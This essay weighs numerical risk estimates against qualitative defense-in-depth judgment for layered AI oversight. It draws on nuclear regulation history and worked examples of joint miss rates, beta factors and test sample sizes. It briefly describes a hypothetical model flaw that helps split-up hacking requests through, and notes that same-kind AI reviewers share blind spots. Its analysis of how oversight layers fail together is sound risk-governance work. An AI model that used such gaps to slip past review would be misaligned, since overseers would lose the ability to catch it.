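# Numerical Risk Estimates and Qualitative Defense-in-Depth Judgment in the Governance of AI

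## Two ways to judge whether layers of oversight will work

Numerical risk estimation and qualitative defense-in-depth judgment are two ways of assessing whether a set of safeguards will prevent a serious accident. A numerical estimate gives the probability that the safeguards fail. A qualitative judgment gives reasons, checked against stated criteria, for expecting them to hold or not. Both methods developed largely in nuclear engineering, and the people who write rules for AI now face the same choice between them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method largely undefined.

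AI oversight usually comes in layers. A company's own reviewers examine a new model, outside specialists may test it, and in some countries a government institute does too. Each is an oversight layer, a body or process that could independently catch a dangerous flaw.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model, and three layers of oversight examine it first: the developer's review team, an outside evaluator and a government institute. The model has a dangerous flaw that none of them knows about. It will help a user break into a power company's network if the user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. A minister wants to know how reliably these layers catch flaws like this one.

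The minister could get a numerical answer, for example that about 2 in 100 dangerous flaws would get past all three layers. This share is the joint miss rate. Each layer also has its own miss rate, the share of dangerous flaws that it fails to catch.

The minister could instead get a reasoned judgment based on diversity criteria, which are qualitative tests of whether the layers differ in ways that make them less likely to fail together. The findings for this arrangement might be as follows.

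| | Review team | Outside evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test copy of the model, training records | Test copy of the model | Test copy of the model, classified threat reports |
| Methods | Automated tests | Automated tests, hired attackers | Hired attackers |
| Staff | Developer's employees | Several former employees of the developer | Civil servants |
| Money | Developer's revenue | Fees from the developer | Public budget |

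An assessor would probably worry least about the institute's money and most about the evidence, since everyone looked at the same test copy. The minister gets a list of places where one cause could make every check fail, with an opinion on how serious they are, but no percentage. Some AI proposals already contain criteria of this sort. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a design for keeping autonomous AI systems within the law, spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organizations.

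### Probabilistic risk assessment

The standard engineering method for estimating risk numerically is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Engineers break an accident into chains of events, assign each event a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used PRAs since the 1970s. Jackson and colleagues trace the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

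The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps in such an assessment. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, which for a reactor is damage to the fuel in the core. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each will occur. Then they work out which further failures would allow each event to lead to that outcome, such as a failed pump together with a failed valve. They calculate the likelihood of each sequence and add up the likelihoods of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome.

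For working out the combinations, analysts draw fault trees. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backward to its causes. Causes joined by AND must all occur; of causes joined by OR, any one is enough. A small tree for the three oversight layers, with invented figures, looks like this:

```
A dangerous flaw gets past all three layers
└─ OR
   ├─ The flaw entered after the test copy was made    (20 in 1,000)
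   └─ AND
      ├─ Review team misses it                         (1 in 10)
      ├─ Outside evaluator misses it                   (1 in 10)
      └─ Government institute misses it                (1 in 10)
```

Of 1,000 dangerous flaws, 20 enter through changes to the model after the developer has made the copy that everyone tests, so nobody can catch them. Each of the three layers independently misses one in ten of the other 980, so all three miss 980 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one. That makes 21 in 1,000, a joint miss rate of 2.1 percent.

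The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome, which analysts call minimal cutsets. Here, either three separate misses together or a late change alone is enough. Finding these combinations can matter more than the arithmetic. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the NRC describes a reactor that loses outside power, then its emergency diesel generators, then its electric cooling pumps. Because the pumps depend on the generators when outside power is lost, the first two failures are enough to stop cooling, however good the pumps are.

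Stating the joint miss rate as "2.1 percent" is false precision, which means giving a number with more certainty than the evidence supports. Nobody in the example really knows that 20 flaws in 1,000 come from late changes. If the realistic range is 5 to 80, the joint miss rate is between 0.6 and 8.1 percent. The NRC warns in its backgrounder that PRA results "can't be reduced to a single number" and describes them as a spread of outcomes, each with a range of frequencies. These ranges are relatively narrow for core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core is seriously damaged. They are wider for how much radioactive material would escape, and widest for deaths and economic losses, which depend on things like the wind.

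A range covers only what the analysts put in the tree. If they had never thought of late changes, the tree would have a single branch and the answer would be 1 in 1,000, about twenty times too low. Estimating the three remaining figures more carefully would not reveal the mistake. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether an analysis has left out ways of failing that nobody thought of. The NRC's glossary distinguishes it from other kinds of uncertainty because it cannot be quantified. The NRC's guidance on handling it includes a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

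A particular worry with AI is that analysts will miss some of the ways a system can fail. Classical PRA assumes that they can identify most of these in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that hide the error.

### Defense in depth and shared failures

Defense in depth means protection by several successive layers, so that safety never depends on just one. The idea began as a military strategy of slowing an attacker with several lines of defense instead of one strong one. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the NRC, illustrates the engineering version with a ship. A ship with four fairly reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine.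 Having more than one thing that can do the job is called redundancy. Total failure is even less likely if some of the engines run on diesel and others on nuclear steam. Having things that do the same job in different ways is called diversity.

Diversity matters because several layers can fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. The NRC's glossary gives the example of contaminated fuel oil that keeps two emergency generators from starting. Adding identical diesel generators would give little protection against this. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems at Fukushima in 2011 held up remarkably well even far beyond their design conditions, but planning around single failures proved inadequate against a tsunami that struck many defenses at once. When the NRC assesses lapses at American plants, it often finds that an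 increased potential for common-cause failure accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

Shared causes of failure can greatly reduce the protection that layers provide. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one AI safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten weaker ones that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 1 in 10, which is worse than the single technique's 1 in 100. Any real set of layers falls somewhere between these two cases.

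The three oversight layers can also fail together. Counting late changes, each layer misses 11.8 percent of dangerous flaws. An analyst who measured the layers separately and multiplied the results would report a joint miss rate of 0.16 percent, but the true rate in the example is thirteen times higher. Engineers often account for shared failures with a beta factor, the assumed fraction of a layer's failures that also disable the other layers.

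In AI, the shared cause of failure may be the AI itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test by attacking it. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, the builder will introduce some flaws that the defender overlooks and the tester never tries to exploit. Three AI reviewers that are all the same kind of model provide redundancy but very little diversity.

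People can justify layers of oversight without having calculated their value. Drouin and colleagues found general agreement in some sixty years of nuclear documents that defense in depth is meant to compensate for uncertainty, including events nobody expected. Their example is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a relief valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed, and the operators took steps that made matters worse. Nobody had foreseen that sequence, but the containment building still prevented a significant release of radioactivity.

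### Three uses of a number

Whether a joint miss rate is good enough depends on how it will be used. Jackson and colleagues write that scenarios without probabilities are hard to use for prioritizing safety measures, setting thresholds or weighing policy options. The number has to meet very different requirements for each of these uses.

Ranking weaknesses is the use of a numerical estimate that requires the least accuracy. In the example, stopping late changes would cut the joint miss rate from 21 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, while halving the evaluator's own misses would cut it only to 20.5. Late changes would be the bigger problem even if they accounted for only 5 flaws in 1,000 instead of 20, so the ranking can be right even when the estimate is badly wrong. The NRC uses PRA this way when it directs inspectors to the plant systems that matter most for safety.

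To compare options, suppose the minister can pay either for a fourth evaluator, who would examine the same test copy, or for the institute to test the final version as well. If the fourth evaluator is as good as the others, the joint miss rate falls to about 20 in 1,000. With the extra test, it falls to about 3 in 1,000, provided the institute catches late flaws as often as any others. Both calculations use the same doubtful figure for late changes, so an error in it moves both results in the same direction, and the extra test gives the lower miss rate across the whole range from 5 to 80. The comparison could still mislead if the options differed in ways the tree left out, for instance if the extra test delayed a fix for some other flaw.

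Declaring something safe enough is far more demanding, because the decision depends on the absolute value of the estimate. Suppose the law allows release if the joint miss rate is below 1 percent. The plausible range in the example runs from 0.6 to 8.1 percent, so the arrangement may pass comfortably or exceed the limit by a factor of eight. An analyst under pressure could reach either verdict by choosing a different figure for late changes, and the range does not include completeness uncertainty.

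### The charges against each approach

The more technical of the two objections to numerical estimates is that they are falsely precise, because joint failures of good safeguards are too rare, and their causes too varied, for anyone to estimate their probability well enough to act on. Statistics is directly relevant here because it can show how many observed cases are needed to support a given claim. Repeated assessments of the same system are also relevant, since if competent teams' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the decimal places in any one team's estimate mean little. So are comparisons between old estimates and the accidents that followed.

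Political misuse is a separate problem, because even a perfectly accurate number can be misused. An official can quote the central figure without its range to close an argument, or a developer can adjust assumptions until the result falls under a legal limit. The evidence is mainly the historical record of what governments and industry did with published risk studies, along with experiments on how people respond to numbers and to words. A fair test has to cover verbal judgments too, since a minister can misuse a written assurance of safety about as easily as a percentage. A list of misused numbers therefore does not by itself show that numbers are worse.

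Critics' first objection to qualitative judgment is that it is vague, and they can find examples in nuclear regulation. Drouin and colleagues compare two current NRC definitions of defense in depth, one built on "successive compensatory measures" and the other on multiple independent and redundant layers, and show that readers could take them to mean different things. The number of layers ranges from two to five across the documents they reviewed. The NRC's glossary gives no formal definition of defense in depth, because that would need the approval of the agency's commissioners. But loose wording is a defect only if it leads to bad or arbitrary verdicts. Researchers can test for this by checking whether different assessors who apply the same criteria reach the same conclusion, and whether teams or programs that differ in the prescribed ways fail together less often.

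The other complaint is that qualitative judgment doesn't establish when to stop adding layers. If layers exist to make up for uncertainty, and some uncertainty always remains, there is always an argument for one more. Equally, little prevents a developer from stopping at two and calling that defense in depth. Tom Kress told a joint meeting of two NRC advisory committees in January 2000 that there was no criterion for limiting defense in depth. Drouin and colleagues found that most of the literature offers no test for when defense in depth is sufficient, and that the few existing tests all rely on risk estimates. In AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

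The best evidence on when to stop adding layers comes from regulators who have had to decide, case by case, that a plant had enough protection. They have long been divided between structuralists, who build layers into the rules and the design as a matter of course, and rationalists, who decide how extensive the layers should be based on what a risk analysis leaves uncertain. Their decisions can show whether a stopping rule can work without a numerical threshold.

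## What statistics can show about rare joint failures

Whether a joint miss rate is falsely precise depends on which of its inputs anyone can know. The weak input is easier to find if we leave out the late changes and assume that each of the three oversight layers misses exactly 10 percent of dangerous flaws. If the layers miss flaws independently, the joint miss rate is 0.1³, or 0.001.

### How far the beta factor moves the answer

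Independence here means that a miss by the review team makes a miss by the evaluator no more likely. The beta factor, the share of a layer's failures that also disable the others, relaxes that assumption. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own analysts, divides a component's total failure probability Q into a part that strikes it alone, (1 − β)Q, and a part that strikes the whole group, βQ. Three layers then fail together if the shared cause strikes or if three separate misses happen to coincide:

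joint miss rate ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

With Q at 10 percent and beta at 0.1, the shared part is 1 percent and the chance of three separate misses is 0.09 cubed, or about 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent. With beta at 0.3, the total is about 3.0 percent.

| Beta factor | Shared misses | Three separate misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
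| 0.1 | 1.00% | 0.07% | 1.07% |
| 0.3 | 3.00% | 0.03% | 3.03% |
| 1 | 10.00% | 0 | 10.00% |

Raising beta from zero to 0.3 increases the joint miss rate thirtyfold, although each layer's own miss rate stays the same. A beta of 0.01 already doubles the joint miss rate, and once beta reaches a few percent, the cubed term adds little and the result is close to beta times 10 percent. An analyst who reports a joint miss rate of 0.001 is therefore making the strong claim that far fewer than one miss in 100 has a shared cause. Jackson and colleagues point out that some models for quantifying cybersecurity risk make a similar assumption by treating their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

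The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a layer either misses alone or fails together with all the others. For its plant models, the NRC uses a formula that also counts partial failures. If half of a layer's shared misses extend to only one of the other two layers, a beta of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of about 1.7 percent instead of 3 percent. But formulas that count partial failures need more inputs, and the NRC still considers the beta factor useful where information about shared failures is scarce.

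Layers that belong to separate organizations can still fail together, so their separation alone does not justify setting beta at zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that failures can be dependent without any contact between the layers because some problems are harder than others. Their argument concerned programs that separate teams write for the same task, which in experiments fail together more often than independence would predict. Suppose nine flaws in ten are easy and each layer misses 5 percent of those, while the remaining tenth are hard and each layer misses 55 percent. Each layer then misses 10 percent of flaws overall, but all three layers miss the same flaw at a rate of 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 1.7 percent, the same as with a beta factor of about 0.16.

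Nuclear engineers estimate dependence between failures from records of past failures, which are becoming scarcer because fewer failures happen. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 164 common-cause failures at US plants from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which a whole group of components failed, fell from 25 to 2. They expect estimation to become steadily harder. The estimates also depend on which records analysts pool. For one class of failure in motor-driven pumps, two pumps fail together in an average of 1.07 percent of cases across all causes, but in 3.47 percent of cases caused by the pumps' environment.

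That is the best-documented field. An analyst choosing a beta factor for three AI oversight bodies would have far less evidence and would struggle to rebut someone who preferred 0.3 to 0.05.

### How many flaws a test would need

Testers could measure the joint miss rate directly instead of using a beta factor. They would plant known flaws in models, test all three layers on each flaw and count how many flaws all three missed.

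If the true joint miss rate is p, at least one layer catches a given flaw with probability 1 − p. The chance that n flaws produce no joint miss is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below some limit, the testers need enough flaws that a clean run would have at most a 5 percent chance of happening if p stood exactly at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

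Showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.01 requires testing 299 flaws without a single joint miss, and showing that it is below 0.001 requires 2,995. If one joint miss occurs, the number needed for the 0.01 limit rises to 473. Good arrangements will often fail this test. If the true joint miss rate is 0.005, half the 0.01 limit, a test with 299 flaws would produce at least one joint miss about 78 percent of the time.

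Oversight bodies don't see that many dangerous flaws. If the three layers examined twelve models a year and each model contained one dangerous flaw, they would need 25 years to reach 299 cases and 250 years to reach 2,995. By then, both the models and the reviewers would be very different. Ordinary case files are also unsuitable evidence because a flaw that every layer misses isn't recorded until it does harm, so the files mostly contain flaws that at least one layer caught.

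Planting flaws avoids this problem only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that software test cases must likewise be statistically representative of what the program will encounter in use, and that engineers have no method for carrying a reliability figure from one environment to another. Testing with three hundred variants of one known trick would give the minister good evidence about that trick but little about other flaws.

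Measuring each layer separately takes far fewer planted flaws. With 300, an analyst could estimate a single layer's miss rate of 10 percent to within about 3.5 percentage points. But multiplying the three layers' rates assumes that they fail independently, and only flaws that all three layers have examined can test that assumption. If 100 flaws go past all three layers, the chance of seeing no joint miss is about 90 percent under independence, 34 percent at a beta of 0.1 and just under 5 percent at a beta of 0.3. A run with no joint misses would therefore be decent evidence against strong dependence, but it would do little to distinguish a beta of 0.1 from zero, even though the joint miss rate is eleven times higher at 0.1.

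### Questions that testing cannot reach

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Weinberg called problems of this kind trans-scientific, meaning that they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly level that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public. A straight-line extrapolation from high doses implies that this dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming the effect directly would require about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence, and 195 million at 60 percent.

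Another example was a catastrophic reactor accident with calculated odds of about one in 10 million per reactor per year. Testing that estimate by running reactors is impractical. Even 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would provide only 10 million reactor-years, and the 3/p rule requires about 30 million without an accident. Weinberg also distrusted the calculation because nobody could prove that the analysts had identified every way a reactor could fail.

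He thought experts should first answer everything that science can answer. The remaining questions should go to formal hearings where opposing experts face cross-examination, and the political process should decide questions of value. Under this approach, researchers would measure the miss rate of each of the three oversight layers, and opposing experts would debate whether the joint miss rate is 0.001.

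A letter in the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The objection has some force for AI oversight. If a layer consists of automated tests, running it on 3,000 planted flaws may mostly require enough computing power. A layer of civil servants who spend weeks on each model would be much harder to test this way, and estimating the joint miss rate requires testing both layers. Easier testing also shifts doubt to the tests themselves. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers had made very long simulated tests of software feasible. Confidence then depended on whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for deciding which outputs were correct.

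The 1993 paper dealt with far smaller probabilities. For civil airliners, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This isn't as extravagant as it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a perfect test record would prove to someone with no prior opinion of the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, they calculated, the chance of getting through another t hours is

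t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. Starting with strong beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on those beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million has to more or less believe in the million before testing begins.

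A good track record is also weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, since the next product may differ from the earlier ones in important ways. The same reasoning applies when a developer cites ten uneventful releases as evidence that its eleventh model is safe. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, combining a track record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

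The aviation standard of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the ground that no available method could support one, and prescribed good development practice instead. Some people later defended the standard by citing Littlewood and Strigini, who in 2011 rejected the reading of their conclusion as a case against numbers. They argued that good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability and that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how much it helps. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If a probabilistic argument shows weak grounds for confidence before a system enters service, they wrote, this is "a benefit, not a defect" of the approach.

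### When the model itself may be wrong

All of the calculations so far take their own assumptions for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a report putting the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given that probability on condition that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The full probability is then

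P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model estimates the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The possibility that the model is right contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate. Since nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, refining its one-in-a-million estimate would barely change the total.

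One percent is a fair guess at the chance that a risk analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do, and hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations. They also examine the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. An error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give the argument a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. The argument did contain a flaw. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe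 the Earth if it had been destroyed. Two outside researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected risk estimate was lower than the original, so a flawed safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that a machine is dangerous, but nobody knew in advance that the correction would lower the estimate.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, an error could just as well have made the risk look too high as too low, but doubt pushes a tiny estimate upward because the true risk can be much higher and only slightly lower. If an analyst is 90 percent sure that the three oversight layers are independent and otherwise expects a beta factor of 0.3, the joint miss rate roughly quadruples, from 0.001 to about 0.004. The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. If the analyst had started from 3 percent and kept a 10 percent chance that the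 layers always fail together, the estimate would rise only to 3.7 percent.

A weakness of the formula is that someone has to estimate how high the risk is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that in their main case, the Large Hadron Collider, we have very little idea what value to use. In the one-in-a-million example, raising that risk from 0.1 to 10 percent raises the total from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,000. The formula therefore works well for discrediting a very small estimate but poorly for replacing it.

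They propose adding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. Like the calculation for oversight layers, this assumes independence, and two safety analyses by people with the same training, working from the same data, may well contain the same mistake. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 900.

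### What survives without a point estimate

A defender of numerical estimates can accept all of this and stop giving a single figure. Littlewood and Strigini asked that risk analysts, at a minimum, rerun their models with different values for the doubtful inputs, including the worst plausible ones. The NRC gives similar advice to analysts who can't tell whether two diesel generator designs are alike enough to share causes of failure.

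Some limits on the joint miss rate hold however the layers' failures depend on each other. A flaw that gets past all three layers has got past the best one, so the joint miss rate can never exceed that layer's miss rate. If each layer misses 10 percent of flaws, the joint rate is between zero and 10 percent, and no beta factor is needed to show this. An upper limit can also be established with a realistic amount of testing. If the institute catches 59 representative planted flaws in a row, the minister could say with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate for flaws of that kind is below 5 percent, without knowing anything about the other two layers. British nuclear guidance in draft in 1991 limited what analysts could claim, never allowing them to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

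Comparisons are even more useful, and they show why dependence deserves most of the attention. Suppose the beta factor is 0.1 and the joint miss rate is 1.07 percent. The minister could add a fourth reviewer who catches nine flaws in ten but has the same blind spots as the others, which would lower the rate to 1.01 percent. A reviewer who misses half of all flaws but shares none of those blind spots would lower it much further, to 0.54 percent. Similarly, Dung and Mai would often favor research on a less reliable AI safety technique over research on a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

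Rankings can also change with the assumptions, so they need checking. For example, the minister might add an ordinary fourth reviewer or fund a training program that halves the miss rate of all three existing layers. Under exact independence, the fourth reviewer gives a slightly lower joint miss rate, 0.010 percent against 0.0125 percent. At a beta of 0.1, the training gives a much lower one, 0.51 percent against 1.01 percent. The order reverses at a beta of about 0.0005, or one shared miss in 2,000. Hardly anyone would defend a beta that low for bodies that all examine the same copy of a model, so the minister can choose the training without knowing the true value.

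The reply therefore justifies using relative numbers, as long as the ranking holds across the plausible range, but it justifies absolute numbers only as loose upper bounds. A release rule would need small absolute figures, which the reply does not justify. With a legal limit of 1 percent, the three layers pass if beta is below about 0.09 and fail if it is above. Distinguishing a beta of 0.08 from one of 0.10 by direct testing would take roughly 20,000 planted flaws.

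## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the use made of its numbers

American nuclear regulators learned to trust relative risk figures more than absolute ones after an absolute figure publicly embarrassed them. The figure came from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, which estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A little over three years later, the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it told its staff to keep using the method.

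### Why the government wanted a probability

Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much companies must pay after a nuclear accident, and it wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a report known as WASH-740 that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that nobody knew the true figure.

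Opponents of nuclear power now had an official estimate of the death toll with no credible probability attached, and they quoted it for years. An update in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown larger. The AEC also obtained two probability estimates, but they disagreed so widely that its staff considered them useless, and it kept the whole update unpublished.

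Until 1966 the AEC could reply that the containment building would hold whatever happened inside it. Then experts reviewing two new plants realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through. The public case for reactor safety now depended on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody had managed to calculate. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years, recalled that the nuclear community then had to argue that such an accident was possible but extremely unlikely.

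Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update, and the AEC promised him a new study instead. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the agency must consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The AEC had omitted the most severe accidents from these statements because it judged them "not credible," and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more support for that claim than the AEC's judgment. The AEC's verbal assurance had thus lost its political effect before the agency had a respectable number that it could misuse.

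Well before the analysts had finished the new study, the AEC had a good idea of the answer it wanted and had chosen the risks to compare with those of reactors. The agency's general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740." James Ramey, an influential commissioner, added a section comparing reactors with cars, airplanes and elevators. Ramey resisted any study of accident consequences until May 1973, when the study's director, Norman Rasmussen, offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work by then. That September he told a congressional hearing that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. None of this proves that anyone rigged the analysis, and Wellock doesn't suggest it.

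### How the study was built

Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the Reactor Safety Study part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it day to day. About 60 people spent three years and $4 million on it. They examined two reactors in detail, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

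The Reactor Safety Study's main innovation was to join fault trees to event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Fault trees give the chance that each system fails, based on records of pumps, valves, operators and maintenance crews. If a pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling failed 1 time in 100, that path would contribute one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years. The team screened thousands of paths and added up the frequencies of the significant ones.

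To estimate the harm, the team combined possible releases of radioactivity with types of weather and numbers of people nearby, which gave 140,000 cases. The main results are below, where "early" deaths are those within about a year of the accident.

| Event | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
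| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

Nuclear experts had long called a meltdown a one-in-a-million event, but Rasmussen's team found it about fifty times more likely. The other rows were more reassuring. They imply that only about 1 core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterward. That fraction depended on assumptions about wind, evacuation and medical care. For example, the team assumed that hospitals across the country would give careful supportive treatment to people with severe radiation exposure. With minimal treatment, early deaths would roughly triple.

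The team also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed much more to the risk than the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, on which regulators had concentrated.

### What the public heard

The NRC inherited the study when it replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975, and it published the final version that October with a twelve-page Executive Summary. The summary's charts compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from airplane crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteors. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely "to produce large numbers of fatalities." The press release, as quoted in documents that NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, dropped the qualification about large numbers and described nuclear plants as 10,000 times "less likely to produce fatal accidents" than other man-made activities.

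The charts also counted only early deaths, as a footnote to the summary explained. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, the study implies fewer than ten early deaths. It also predicts about 170 additional cancers a year, tapering off over a few decades, which adds up to thousands of cases. The NRC wrote in the press release that such effects would be difficult to detect. This was true, because about 17,000 cancers a year would normally occur in the same population, but the additional cancers could still far outnumber the early deaths on the chart.

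In its most memorable comparison, the study estimated that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths somewhere among 100 reactors was about as likely in a given year as a meteor killing that many Americans. In January 1979 Jim Lehrer, introducing *Nuclear Reactors*, a discussion of the study on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, said its major finding was that "a serious nuclear accident" was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years. Lehrer was a careful journalist with the study's critics and defenders beside him, but he applied the estimate for accidents that deadly to serious accidents in general. The study put the chance of a core melt among those reactors at 1 in 200 per year, which is 5,000 times higher.

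Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, said on the same program that supporters had used the study to help pass Price-Anderson legislation. Before the study existed, the AEC had inserted a note into environmental impact statements saying that the Reactor Safety Study would address the worst accidents. The Executive Summary disclaimed any judgment about whether the risk was acceptable, but its many pages of favorable comparisons probably led most readers to form one.

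### What was wrong with the number

At Udall's prompting, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included earlier critics and defenders of the study. The group reported its findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated." Rasmussen's team had claimed that its probabilities were right to within a factor of five in either direction. The reviewers thought that factor was too small but declined to propose another.

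One reason was thin data. Rasmussen's team sometimes derived a probability distribution from a few data points, and often borrowed failure rates from equipment outside the nuclear industry. Lewis and colleagues accepted the borrowing as the best anyone could do, but thought the final figure should have reflected the resulting uncertainty. They also objected to extending results from two reactors to a hundred without allowing for differences among them. The boiling-water reactor in the study had an automatic pump shutoff that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors lacked it.

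Common-cause failure caused the most trouble. The reviewers' prime example was the chance that three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. Rasmussen's team calculated two extremes:

- If the rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a trillion (0.0001³).
- If 1 percent of single failures involve all three rods, they fail together 1 time in a million (0.01 × 0.0001).

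The second assumption amounts to a beta factor of 0.01. The team then took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, some 500 times higher. Nobody believed that the rods were perfectly independent, yet that assumption made the answer a thousand times smaller than the upper figure. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

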